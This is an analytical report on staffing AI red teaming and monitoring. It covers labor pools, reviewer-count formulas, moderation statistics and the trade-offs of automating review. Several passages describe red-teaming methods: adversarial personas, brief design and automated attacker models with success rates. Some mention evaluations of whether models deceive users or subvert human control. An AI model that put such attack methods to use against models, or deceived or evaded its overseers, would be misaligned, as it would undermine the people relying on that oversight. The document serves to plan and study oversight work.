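# Staffing AI Red Teaming and Monitoring: Labor Supply, Pay, Turnover and the Quality of Oversight

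## The work, and the people who do it now

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find its faults. Monitoring means watching AI systems in use, with software and people, to catch misuse or bad behavior. Most red teaming happens before a company releases a system to the public, though testing often continues after release, when monitoring begins. Oversight covers both, along with the decisions people make about what they find.

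The U.S. military coined the term "red team" during the Cold War for members of its own forces who played the Soviet Union in wargames. Computer security borrowed it for staff who break into systems to simulate a real attack, and AI developers borrowed it from computer security (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*). An AI red team may still look for security holes, but it increasingly tries to provoke a model into hateful, pornographic or dangerous answers so that developers can prevent such answers. Monitoring owes more to content moderation, the job of reviewing social media posts and deciding which to remove.

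Anyone who staffs AI red teaming and monitoring needs to know who will do the work at scale, and how pay, turnover and the distribution of expertise affect which problems get caught. There is little direct research on AI oversight workers, and much of the useful evidence comes from related occupations.

### Monitoring: one flagged account

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a ChatGPT user in Canada who had been describing gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal. Management decided against it and only blocked the account. A spokesperson later said the activity had not met the company's threshold, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Police allege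 that eight months after the account was flagged, the user killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, DW reported. In September 2026 the province sued OpenAI in California over the lack of a warning, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

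OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which the company published two months after the shooting, describes the route such a case now takes. First, software scans what users do and picks out cases, called flags, for a person to look at. The software includes classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material.

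A human reviewer then reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behavior over time. The context matters because someone writing a thriller and someone planning an attack may type much the same sentence. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, find that the user broke the rules, or escalate the case, which means passing it to someone more expert for closer review.

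OpenAI investigates in depth only a limited subset of cases, those with signs of serious real-world harm. Staff rate the risk against structured criteria and can consult mental health and behavioral experts. Afterward, the company may close the account and try to stop the user from opening another. If the conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to other people, it notifies the police. A case can meet the criteria even if the user never states a target, a means and a time. Users can appeal bans, and someone has to review those appeals too.

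The Tumbler Ridge case went wrong late in this chain. The software flagged the account, and employees read the posts, took them seriously and argued about them. The case went no further because management judged that it did not meet the threshold for calling the police. More first-line reviewers would probably not have changed that, but a different rule might have. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026), OpenAI maintained that changes it had since made would have sent the messages to law enforcement. This is one case, and the public knows of it only because it ended in killings. It doesn't show how often a real danger is missed earlier, when a hurried reviewer dismisses a flag and nobody opens it again.

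Public figures also don't show how much work passes along the chain. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or just over two a day, but Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Child safety reports are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for child exploitation cases, for January to June 2026, or about 700 a day. Neither number includes the flags that reviewers read and dismissed, which a staffing plan needs most. On the size of the workforce, OpenAI wrote in 2025 only of "a small team" with the authority to ban accounts, in a passage that Al-Sibai quoted in the magazine Futurism.

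### Red teaming: from brief to report

Red teamers usually work in time-limited exercises. Each opens with a brief, the instructions on what to attack and which harms to look for. Some briefs are very loose. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once asked several hundred untrained crowdworkers (people who take on small online tasks) to "make the AI behave badly" and let them decide how. For its GPT-4 model, OpenAI first guessed which areas carried the highest risk, tested those and adjusted as it went. Researchers have started to treat the wording of briefs as a variable to study, as in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which draws on past exercises and simulations.

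In a small exercise from *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 participants tried to draw harmful behavior out of language models. Each session lasted 45 minutes, except that one participant stopped ten minutes early. Participants made 82 attempts, or about one every eleven minutes per person. Prompts averaged only 17 words, but an attempt took nearly seven exchanges with the model on average, and one took 26. Most of the work was therefore presumably reading answers and deciding what to try next. On a standard workload questionnaire, participants gave effort the highest score.

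Gillespie and colleagues describe what a red teamer may have to do in such a session. The worker plays an adversary, such as an online harasser, invents a plan that person might follow, and assesses the model's output for harm. Sometimes the persona is innocent, such as a user with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice. Some red teamers first have to research a hateful group to learn how its members behave.

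After the session, someone has to judge the results. In the 20-person exercise, 52 of the 82 attempts counted as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as ambiguous. About one result in six therefore had no clear answer, much the same difficulty a reviewer has with a borderline flag. Exercises assign this work differently. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged the answers they had provoked themselves. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* catalogues manual exercises and lists seventeen works under prompting and four under evaluation.

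Red teamers produce a written report. In *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Shaw and colleagues (2024) planned a workshop exercise modeled on the open-ended tasks that companies set for expert red teamers. Groups sorted by expertise would get a short walkthrough, write prompts for a popular chatbot and turn in one page of findings. More parties handle the reports from longer engagements. In the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit's evaluators keep editorial control of their report, but OpenAI receives it before release and can request redactions, while an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the complete text. Gillespie and colleagues consider it unclear how many of the problems that red teams identify have led to any repair.

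### The four labor pools

**Cybersecurity professionals** test whether an attacker could break into a system, steal information from it or repurpose it. Large technology companies employ them on salaried in-house teams, and Google describes its AI red team as "ethical hackers". A smaller company may instead hire a security firm or one of the newer AI specialists, such as Mindgard. In-house staff have secure jobs and usually understand how models work. Gillespie and colleagues doubt that this knowledge is enough to identify social harms, and add that employees may be unable to refuse assignments or raise concerns publicly. Some professionals also volunteer, as at DEF CON, a hacking conference where over 2,000 volunteers, including novices and children, attacked large language models in 2023.

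**AI safety researchers and evaluators** investigate how a model itself behaves, for example whether it deceives its users or works around human control. They work for the AI companies or for small outside organizations, many of them nonprofits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, explains that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces. But in November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations whose staff would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

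Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a four-month project in which a team of six will examine, among other things, whether training gives models a reason to subvert human control. Transluce's stay at OpenAI lasts six weeks from early December. Its staff take no payment from OpenAI, which supplies the computing, devices and workspace and must approve each person. GovAI's researchers want assessments to be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter, which would turn these short visits into permanent jobs.

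**Expert contractors** bring knowledge from another field for the length of a project. AI companies need them because the testing covers so many subjects. For GPT-5, OpenAI coordinated outside assessments on topics from laboratory biology to offensive cybersecurity. For GPT-4, it had enlisted more than 50 experts, mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the industry's name for departments that deal with abuse. The same catalogue of manual red teaming lists domain experts in nine published works, expert red teamers in four and crowdworkers in two. Contractors usually work remotely. Some deal directly with the AI company, while others come through a contract marketplace, a firm that matches hourly contractors to AI companies' projects.

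**Outsourced moderators and data workers** review content, apply rules to it and label it. Data workers label, write or rate material used to train or test AI. Many work, in an office or from home, for an outsourcing vendor, a firm that employs people to do another company's work, often in a lower-wage country. Others do piecework on crowdsourcing sites. Gillespie and colleagues see growing efforts to move red teaming from company employees to these vendors, following what they regard as a Silicon Valley habit.

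### Where the jobs overlap, and where they don't

People already move between red teaming, content moderation and data labeling, which makes it harder to plan for each pool separately. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, grouped the three jobs as "responsible AI content work". In the summer of 2023 they surveyed 67 people who did such work and interviewed 22. Of the 67, 25 did more than one of the three jobs. Twenty of the 51 moderators also labeled data, and five of the nine red teamers also did labeling or moderation. The overlap was greater among the interviewees, where six of the seven red teamers did other content work. A company that recruits red teamers and moderators separately may well be competing with itself for the same workers.

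The study included only nine red teamers, whom the researchers found through contacts and referrals. The researchers did not ask who the employers were, so it is unknown how many of the full-time employees worked for vendors. They also counted only the testing of AI outputs for harm as red teaming, which excluded specialists who look for security holes and most of what an alignment evaluator does. The overlap therefore holds for the content side of red teaming, and gives no reason to think that a moderator could test a network's defenses. The testing of GPT-4 is better evidence of a link between moderation and cybersecurity, because people from both backgrounds took part.

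Red teamers have to produce harmful material as well as read it, whereas moderators only read what others have made. One worker whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed had to "generate and also test, moderate, and sift through" the worst of the internet, and read white supremacist blogs to absorb how people there use language. Gillespie and colleagues quote a red teamer's motto for the job: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Success at the task can harm workers' health by making them think worse of themselves. Employers also have to hire for a different skill, because red teaming rewards thinking of something new, while moderation rewards applying rules consistently.

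The median red teamer in the survey also spent fewer hours reviewing or generating content, at 15 a week, while 61 percent of all respondents spent 30 to 40. A manager who budgets a moderator's hours for each red teamer will therefore budget too many. Some red teamers work through prompts that others have prepared. One was relieved not to have invented them, but the job then looks much like labeling.

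Computer scientists treat red teaming as a way of assessing a model, and they care whether it is effective and replicable. Gillespie and colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, argue that it is also a kind of labor, and that the results depend on who does it and who employs them. Their essay presents no new data and relies on the history of social media. The platforms first had their own engineers and employees judge harmful content, partly by the rule "Feel bad? Take it down", and often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. An AI company that tests its models with whoever is already on staff could repeat the mistake.

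The history is a reasonable guide, although a model's developers can test for a known list of harms, which the early platforms never tried. Some workers have reached the same view from experience. One red teamer told Zhang and colleagues that "you don't want a team full of white guys testing the feature", but also warned that people who keep meeting offensive material about their own group can suffer for it over time. This is one practitioner's judgment, and it doesn't rest on a count of what either kind of team found.

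## Estimating how many reviewers are needed

The number of reviewers a monitoring operation needs depends mostly on how many flags its software raises and how long a person spends on each. The basic calculation is one line:

reviewers = (flags per week × hours per flag) ÷ (productive hours per reviewer per week × share of staff present)

Productive hours are the hours a reviewer spends on cases, after breaks, training and meetings. The share present allows for holidays and sick leave.

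### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has 10 million sessions a day and its software flags 0.05% of them, or 35,000 a week. At 4 minutes each, the flagged sessions take about 2,333 hours a week to read. A reviewer with 30 productive hours a week who is present 85% of the time averages 25.5 hours, so the company needs about 92 reviewers.

Now suppose that 100 of the day's sessions are real problems, and that the software flags 90 of them and wrongly flags fewer than one in 2,000 harmless sessions. That is a good detector, but harmless sessions are so numerous that 4,910 of the 5,000 flags are false alarms, and precision (the share of flags that are real problems) is 1.8%. Each reviewer sees about 380 flags a week, of which about seven are real. The company pays for 3.7 hours of reading per real problem.

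The answer is very sensitive to the inputs, as the same invented example shows when one of them changes at a time:

| Change to the example | Reviewers |
|---|---|
| No change | 92 |
| Software flags 0.01% of sessions | 18 |
| Software flags 0.1% of sessions | 183 |
| 2 minutes per case | 46 |
| 10 minutes per case | 229 |
| 25 productive hours a week | 110 |
| A second reviewer reads every case | 183 |
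| A second reviewer reads one case in ten | 101 |
| Specialists spend 45 minutes on 2% of cases | 112 |

The last row is easy to overlook because only 100 cases a day go to specialists, but handling those cases takes about 20 more people, who are expensive to employ.

Raising fewer flags reduces the number of reviewers needed, but more real problems go unseen. Suppose the company sets a stricter threshold, and the software raises only 1,000 flags a day, which catch 70 of the 100 real problems. Precision rises to 7% and the team shrinks to 18, but 20 more real problems a day never reach a reviewer. Whether catching those 20 is worth 74 salaries depends on the kind of problem, and a company might reasonably decide differently for spam and for threats of violence.

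The result is also a minimum. The formula assumes that flags arrive evenly, so a team this size falls behind when they come in bursts. It counts only trained reviewers already in the job, not the hiring needed to replace those who leave. It leaves out people who review appeals or check other reviewers' work.

### Round-the-clock cover

If a threat of violence comes in at 3 a.m., someone may have to read it before morning. Staffing one seat around the clock means covering 168 hours a week. A person on a 40-hour contract who is present 85% of the time covers 34 hours, so one seat takes about five people. If someone also has to cover the seat during breaks and meetings, each person covers only 25.5 hours and the seat takes nearly seven people.

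Round-the-clock cover requires few extra reviewers on a large team, at least when flags come in evenly. The 92 reviewers in the example would put about 19 people at their desks at any hour. A small service with 200 flags a day has work for fewer than four reviewers, but it needs five to keep one person on duty at all times and ten to keep two. Any language or specialty that needs its own night cover adds another five.

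Cybersecurity has long had to staff this way. A security operations center is a team that watches an organization's computer systems for signs of attack. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that 79% of these centers run around the clock and that the most common size was two to ten people. Crowley advises most organizations to plan for ten full-time equivalents, enough to fill two seats by the arithmetic above. Those ten also have to do engineering and threat intelligence and respond to attacks, so many centers presumably have one person watching at night, or someone on call.

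### Red teaming

A red team has no stream of flags to work through. Its workload depends on how many releases the company plans, how many risk areas each release needs tested, and in how many languages. The calculation is otherwise similar:

testers = (risk areas × languages × hours per combination) ÷ (productive hours per tester per week × weeks available)

In another invented case, a model needs testing for 12 risk areas in 5 languages, which makes 60 combinations. If each takes 40 hours to test and write up, the work takes 2,400 hours. With three weeks before launch and 25.5 hours per tester per week, the company needs about 31 testers. Retesting a quarter of the combinations after developers make fixes raises that to about 39.

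Forty hours per combination is a modest allowance. In the 20-person exercise described earlier, participants made an attempt about every eleven minutes, and at that rate forty hours would allow some 200 attempts with no time left for the report. For comparison, Apollo Research's embedded project occupies six people for four months, or roughly 2,600 hours at the same weekly rate. Testers may also work fewer hours a week than assumed. The nine red teamers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed spent a median of 15 hours a week on content, and at that pace the same release would need 53 people.

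The work comes in bursts, which complicates staffing. Four such releases a year add up to 9,600 hours, a full year's work for about seven people. A company that employed 31 people permanently would have work for them less than a quarter of the time, and one that employed seven would need just over three months per release. Companies usually keep a small permanent team to write the briefs and retain knowledge between releases, and hire outsiders for the weeks before launch.

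Security operations centers do something similar for ordinary security red teaming. In Crowley's survey, 254 of the 423 respondents who said how they handle red teaming (60%) outsourced some or all of it. For sorting incoming alerts, which is continuous, 183 of 443 (41%) did. Crowley attributes the difference partly to red teaming being project work.

### A test against social media platforms

Only social media companies publish both staff numbers and decisions on a large scale. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the biggest platforms to report every six months on how they moderate content. These reports provide real numbers for the formula, although the fit is poor.

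Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts and comments in the EU from January to June 2025, 81% of them automatic. Including the tables for ads, Marketplace listings, closed accounts and restricted services, about 14.8 million measures were not fully automatic. If each took 4 minutes and each reviewer spent 25.5 hours a week on reviews, this would be work for about 1,500 reviewers. Meta listed 7,932 reviewers for the EU's official languages, and about 4,600 more worldwide for material such as nudity that needs no language skills.

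Several things explain the difference. The reviewers also cover Instagram, and most of Instagram's removals aren't in the 14.8 million. Two-thirds of the 7,932 reviewers work in Spanish or Portuguese, and Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, note that Meta also uses reviewers in these languages for content from outside the EU. Most important for a staffing plan, Meta counts only the measures it took, so the removal figures leave out posts that reviewers read and left up, which take just as long to review.

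Complaints add to reviewers' workload. Facebook users lodged 2.25 million complaints about removed posts in those six months, half as many as the 4.5 million removals that weren't automatic, and Meta restored 786,000 items. Software may well have settled some of the complaints, since the median one took under an hour. An AI company that bans accounts should still expect appeals to be a significant part of the work. Across all the platforms the law covers, companies reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

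The result for TikTok is similar. Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. The other 6 million or so involved human review, for which the formula estimates some 620 reviewers. TikTok had 3,738 moderators, six times the estimate, compared with about five times for Facebook.

I don't think the figures justify multiplying the cases an AI company acts on by five or six to estimate how many its reviewers read, because nobody outside the platforms knows how much of the gap comes from dismissed cases and how much from the way cases are counted. In the invented chatbot example, reviewers read about 56 flags for each real problem.

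The platforms reported precision of between 86% and nearly 100% for the second half of 2025, far above 1.8%, in data that Trujillo and colleagues collected. But those figures describe automated moderation, where software can act alone on the cases where its confidence is highest. The flags that reach human reviewers are presumably the less certain ones, and the platforms don't report precision for those separately.

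Moderator numbers have fallen at the three platforms with figures for more than one date:

| Platform | EU moderators, earlier | EU moderators, latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | 7,932 (first half of 2025) | about 5,900 (first half of 2026) | Meta; Social Media Today |
| TikTok | 6,354 (October 2024) | 3,738 (first half of 2026) | Social Media Today |
| X | 2,294 (November 2023) | 1,059 (second half of 2025) | Social Media Today |

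The published removal counts are too unreliable to confirm that software took over the work, though that is the obvious explanation. TikTok reported 27.8 million removals in the first half of 2025 (*Digital Services Act*, 2025) and about 112 million in the second half. Much of the increase may come from comments, which TikTok included for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Dividing removals by the number of moderators would make TikTok's staff appear several times more productive in the second half.

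Platforms report each moderation decision to a public database and publish totals in their own reports, but the two sources' figures differ even for the same six months. For the second half of 2025, Trujillo and colleagues found 169 million actions that TikTok had taken on its own initiative in the database and 259 million in its report. For YouTube's user content, the counts were 0.17 million and 30 million. They found inconsistencies for all eight platforms they studied and could not tell from the data which source was more accurate. The moderator counts have problems too. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators who aren't assigned to any language and gave no context for the number.

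### A test against security operations centers

Security alerts resemble AI flags more closely than social media posts do, because most are false alarms and a person has to investigate to find out which. The SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which a vendor sponsored, has a calculation much like the one above. An organization that spent 10 minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would need nearly 94 analysts working without breaks. That figure is 750 hours divided by an eight-hour day, which leaves out weekends, holidays and analysts' other work. At 25.5 hours a week per person, the organization would need 206 analysts.

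Real teams are much smaller. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveyed 649 practitioners in North America, CIO Dive reported. Their organizations received 4,330 alerts a day on average, had seven people to manage them and investigated 37%, according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). By the same formula, those seven people could spend 57 seconds on each alert they investigated.

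Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reported another survey, of 250 security professionals, that put the average investigation at 75 minutes. At that rate, the alerts that Ponemon's average organization investigated would have needed about 550 analysts. "Investigate" clearly has different meanings in the two surveys. Software probably closes many alerts in bulk, and the 75 minutes may be the time until a case closes, with the analyst doing other things meanwhile.

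Averages are misleading here as well, because a few very large organizations probably pull up figures like 4,330. Only a little over a quarter of the organizations in the second survey had more than 500 alerts a day. But even 50 alerts a day, with 72% of them investigated for 75 minutes each, would take 12 analysts, which is more than Crowley's whole team of ten.

The share of alerts that nobody investigates is 28% in that survey and 63% in both Ponemon's and one of 1,450 practitioners by the security company Vectra AI. The Vectra survey counted 2,992 alerts a day, down from 3,832 a year earlier (TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026)). Companies that sell software for handling alerts paid for all three surveys and benefit if customers feel overwhelmed, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. It is still believable that many alerts go uninvestigated,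 because it is nearly impossible for teams of this size to read them all carefully.

This is a warning for AI companies that set the budget before estimating how many reviewers they need. If the invented chatbot company hired 40 reviewers instead of the 92 given by the formula, the number of flags would not fall, so reviewers would either spend 1 minute 45 seconds on each flag or leave more than half unread. A manager given a fixed headcount can work out in advance which of the two to expect.

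### What AI companies do not publish

AI companies don't publish the figures an outsider would need to make this estimate. These include the number of flags per day, the share that software closes without a person, the minutes a reviewer spends on each case, precision, the share of cases that go to specialists, the number of reviewers, and, for red teaming, the hours spent per release.

The figures AI companies publish are mostly outcomes, which are a poor guide to workload. OpenAI's roughly 200 police referrals in a quarter would occupy only three people even if each referral took five hours.

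A company can measure most of these inputs itself before hiring anyone. Meta first runs new detection software in a mode that only records what the software would have done, and has people check the results. An AI company that did this for a few weeks would learn its flag rate. It could also time reviewers as they check a random sample of several hundred flags, which would show the minutes per case and give a first estimate of precision. If precision is near 2%, the sample will contain only a handful of real problems and the estimate will be rough, so the company should use a larger sample for any category of harm where it plans to cut the number of flags.

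## Deciding what AI does and what people do

The staffing estimates so far assume that a person reads every flag and tries every attack. AI can now do much of both jobs, so a company has to decide how to split the work before it sets a headcount. In monitoring, AI can pick out cases for people to decide, or it can decide them itself while people check a sample. In red teaming, AI can carry out the attacks while people write the brief and read the results. Many companies will want one arrangement for spam and another for threats of violence.

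### AI filters and people decide

OpenAI describes this arrangement for serious cases. It suits decisions that are hard to undo and could do serious harm if wrong, such as calling the police, and it means someone can explain the decision and be held accountable for it.

Its main weakness is that reviewers, however careful, can't catch what the filter misses, such as the ten real problems a day at the hypothetical chatbot company. They can also easily get into the habit of dismissing flags when nearly all of them are false alarms.

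Newer models can also summarize a case and recommend a decision. This should save reading time, but reviewers then have to judge the recommendation too. In May 2026, ISC2, a cybersecurity membership organization, surveyed 856 professionals in the field who use AI at work (ISC2, 2026). Over the past year, 35% had spent less time on hands-on work, 32% more, and 33% reported no change. In the same period, 65% had spent more time deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations, and 63% had spent more time checking AI output. Nearly nine in ten said AI recommendations had led to wrong outcomes at their organization.

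The survey collected people's impressions of a year, not timesheets, and left out professionals who don't use AI. It also didn't measure output, so some teams may have handled more alerts in the same hours. Still, the results are a reason not to budget for savings in advance. A manager who plans to halve the minutes per case because AI will write the summaries should time a few hundred cases first.

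Organizations also need to settle who is responsible for decisions made with AI. Half of ISC2's respondents said their organization holds the human decision-maker accountable when an AI recommendation is wrong, while 18% said responsibility was ambiguous or had no clear owner. Reviewers who expect to be blamed have reason to recheck everything, while those whose managers count cases per hour have reason to accept whatever the software suggests. Among respondents whose stress had risen, 76% spent extra time deciding when to trust AI, compared with 57% of those whose stress had fallen, although the survey can't show which caused the other.

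### AI decides and people sample

The cheaper arrangement lets software act alone and has people check some of its decisions afterward. Suppose the chatbot company adds a more capable model that reads the 5,000 daily flags and closes 4,000 of them as false alarms:

| Arrangement | Reviewers |
|---|---|
| People read all 5,000 flags | 92 |
| AI closes 4,000 and nobody checks them | 18 |
| AI closes 4,000 and people check 5% of those | 22 |
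| The same, but the remaining flags take 8 minutes each instead of 4 | 40 |

The last row is the most realistic, because the model closes the easy cases and leaves people the hard ones.

Checking 5% of the flags the model closes takes fewer than four people and is well worth doing. If the model wrongly closes nine of the 90 real problems it receives each day, the sample will include about three of those mistakes a week. After two months the company would have found about 25, enough to roughly estimate the model's error rate.

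Finding what the first filter missed is much harder. Almost ten million sessions that the software never flagged contain ten real problems, so people would have to read about a million sessions at random to find one. At 4 minutes each, that would take 67,000 hours. Companies can therefore measure wrong interventions with little work, but the harm they miss stays mostly unknown.

Published accuracy figures have the same bias. According to Social Media Today, TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025 proved correct. That figure covers only posts the software acted on, not harmful posts it left up. The software made about 105 million removals in the EU in those six months, so a 2.4% error rate would mean about 2.5 million mistaken removals, or nearly 14,000 a day.

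Some of those users will appeal. Out-of-court dispute bodies in the EU overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. People tend to appeal when they expect to win, so the error rate across all decisions is probably far lower.

Automated decisions make most sense where a company can undo a mistake, for example by restoring a post or reopening an account. The European Commission (2025) told the European Parliament that the EU's Digital Services Act allows social media platforms to automate moderation and sets no specific rules on resources, but requires platforms to be open about their use of automation and to handle complaints.

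### TikTok's cuts to human moderation

TikTok has moved a long way toward automated decisions. In October 2024, while planning mass job cuts in its UK safety teams, it said automated technologies removed 80% of violating content (TBIJ, *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams*, 2024). In August 2025 it told its London trust and safety staff that their jobs were at risk, and around 400 moderators had lost their jobs by Christmas (TechRepublic, *Sacked TikTok UK Staff Launch Legal Action Over Union Vote Timing*). In the second quarter of 2026 it removed more than 188 million videos worldwide, over 97% of them through automated detection (Elton, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, 2026).

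TikTok argued that automation was faster and more consistent and spared moderators from graphic material, according to Quinn's *Campaigners Demand TikTok "Comes Clean" Over AI Job Cuts*. It added that about a third of the affected London jobs were in a team that did work such as data labeling. TikTok told a committee of MPs that its own analysis pointed to a "positive impact on user safety", but the committee complained that the company had supplied neither the data nor the risk assessment, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025).

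In a later letter to the committee's chair, TikTok (2026) did provide some figures. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, the share of removed videos taken down within 24 hours rose from 87.8% to 93.7%, and the share removed before anyone watched them rose from 80.1% to 93%. Both figures cover only videos that TikTok caught. Removals also fell from 0.7% to 0.5% of published videos, which could mean that users posted less harmful material or that TikTok missed more. The London redundancies were only completed toward the end of 2025, so the figures can't show how well moderation worked without those staff.

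The workers dispute TikTok's reasons for the job cuts and object to the timing. Foxglove, a nonprofit that supports the moderators, reports in *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London* that they received notice seven days before a ballot on forming a union and two months after TikTok announced more than 500 new UK jobs. It also says that internal documents from May 2025 included plans for human moderation in London until at least the end of the year and listed categories of content that needed human judgment. One moderator accused TikTok of sending the jobs to countries where it can pay people less. Three former employees have taken the company to an employment tribunal, and TikTok calls their claim baseless.

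According to Foxglove, TikTok moderators complained that they often had as little as six seconds to decide on a video, and they knew they couldn't do the job properly at that speed. If so, TikTok replaced rushed human judgments, and comparing the software with them sets a lower standard than comparing it with careful reviewers.

It is also unclear how much of the change was due to automation. In its letter to MPs, TikTok credited "third parties and specialist teams" as well as AI. When it cut more safety jobs in July 2026, it said it was concentrating staff in key hubs and did not attribute the cuts to AI moderation, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reported that the company planned 320 new posts there but about 300 fewer workers overall.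 TikTok also reported spending $2 billion on trust and safety in 2025, the same amount it had expected to spend in 2024, which doesn't suggest that it simply replaced people with cheap software.

Automation, relocation and a labor dispute happened together, so outsiders can't tell whether moderation got better or worse. An AI company planning a similar change could test the effect before cutting any jobs. It could have unhurried reviewers and the software separately decide the same random sample of cases, then look closely at every disagreement.

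### AI attacks and people write the brief

In automated red teaming, one model writes prompts, sends them to the model under test, reads the answers and tries again, and another model usually scores the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated and 38 manual.

However, the number of papers on a method does not measure its share of the labor. A few researchers can write a paper on an automated method, while the DEF CON event alone drew over 2,000 volunteers. The review also covered only public reports, and one of its two search phrases was "automated red-teaming".

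The study then tested how much the people who write the brief still affect the results. The researchers took five briefs that Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human red teamers. A language model rewrote each brief to name one of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, or harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models that anyone can download. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model scored each answer out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a successful attack.

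| Feature of the brief | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Examples of harmful behavior | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Detail on the target harm | low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |

The kind of harm named in the brief mattered almost as much as the model being attacked. In the researchers' statistical analysis, a typical change of target model multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 1.31, compared with about 1.24 for a typical change in the kind of harm. So when a red team reports few problems, the model may be safe or the brief may be poor. The most detailed briefs worked best for psychological harm, while the broadest worked best for physical harm and harm to autonomy.

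The evidence is weaker for examples and definitions than for the kind of harm and the level of detail, because the researchers deliberately varied only the last two. Examples and definitions came with the original briefs, and there were only five of those, so some other difference between the briefs could explain the gaps. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the test with a frontier model as the attacker. But no people acted as attackers, so it is unknown whether human red teamers respond to a brief in the same way.

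This arrangement moves experts' time to the beginning and end of the work. The hypothetical release described earlier needed 31 testers for three weeks. If people spent only 4 hours on the brief for each of its 60 combinations of risk area and language, and 8 hours checking and writing up the results, the work would fall to 720 hours, or about nine testers. A poor brief does more harm under this arrangement, though, because the AI will follow it through thousands of attacks with no human tester there to depart from it and notice other problems.

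People also have to check the model that does the scoring, because it can repeat the same error throughout the results. One person could read a random 400 of the 20,812 answers, at 4 minutes each, in 27 hours, or about a week's work. That would show, to within about five percentage points, how often a human judge disagrees with the model. The reading still exposes people to disturbing text. The researchers found accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed their own results.

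### Should automation support red teamers or replace them?

In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue that automation should make red teamers better at their work and leave them in charge of it. They point to content moderation, where companies automated to handle more posts at lower cost and pushed the remaining moderators to work faster without more support. They say this led to high turnover and lawsuits. They favor tools that produce variations on prompts written by experts, train newcomers on material that gets gradually more severe, and redraw distressing images in a less realistic style.

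They also doubt that automated methods can adapt to local circumstances. Moderation software has removed harmless pictures of women breastfeeding and missed hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. Moderators, by contrast, build up knowledge of subjects such as terrorism.

Some of this argument is out of date. The moderation failures came from older classifiers, and current models are much better at reading context. They also work at a scale that people can't match. At the pace of the earlier 20-person exercise, 22,500 attempts would take more than 4,000 hours. For known kinds of harm, where the task is to try many variations in many languages, AI now does much of the work better than people. Using it also spares people from spending their days inventing abuse. Zhang and colleagues accept that automation can reduce this exposure. If AI can do a distressing task as well as a person, preserving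 the person's skills is a poor reason to keep assigning it to them.

Their case is stronger on judgment. Someone has to decide which harms to look for and recognize when the AI has tested them badly, and people who never attack a model themselves may lose that ability. A reasonable compromise is to keep some of the work manual. Testing six of the 60 combinations by hand, at 40 hours each, would occupy about three people for the three weeks before launch. Comparing their findings with the AI's on the same six would also show what each had missed.

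### Where the next senior staff come from

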